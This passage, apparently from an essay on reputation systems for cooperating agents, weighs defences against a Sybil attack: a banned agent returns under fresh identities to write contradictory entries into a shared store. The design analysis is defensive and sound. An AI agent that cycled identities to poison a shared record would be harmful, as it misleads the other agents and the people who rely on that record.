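Newcomers are harder to judge because a banned agent with a new name looks the same as a new agent. Under the second of Bhardwaj's formulas, a new identity starts with full trust and could write roughly 42 contradictory entries before the system blocked it. If agents can create identities freely, an attacker can repeat this indefinitely. Starting everyone below the blocking threshold would stop the attack, but honest newcomers would be unable to write and so would have little chance to show that they are reliable.

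A deposit makes each new name cost something, but it favours a wealthy attacker over a poor newcomer. Vouching avoids this but excludes honest agents that no member knows. Another option is to let newcomers write at once but have readers wait for a second source before acting on what a newcomer has written, much as the sceptical robots did. An attacker could supply the second source with another new name, so the confirmation would have to come from an established member. The wait would also delay a true warning that only the newcomer could give.
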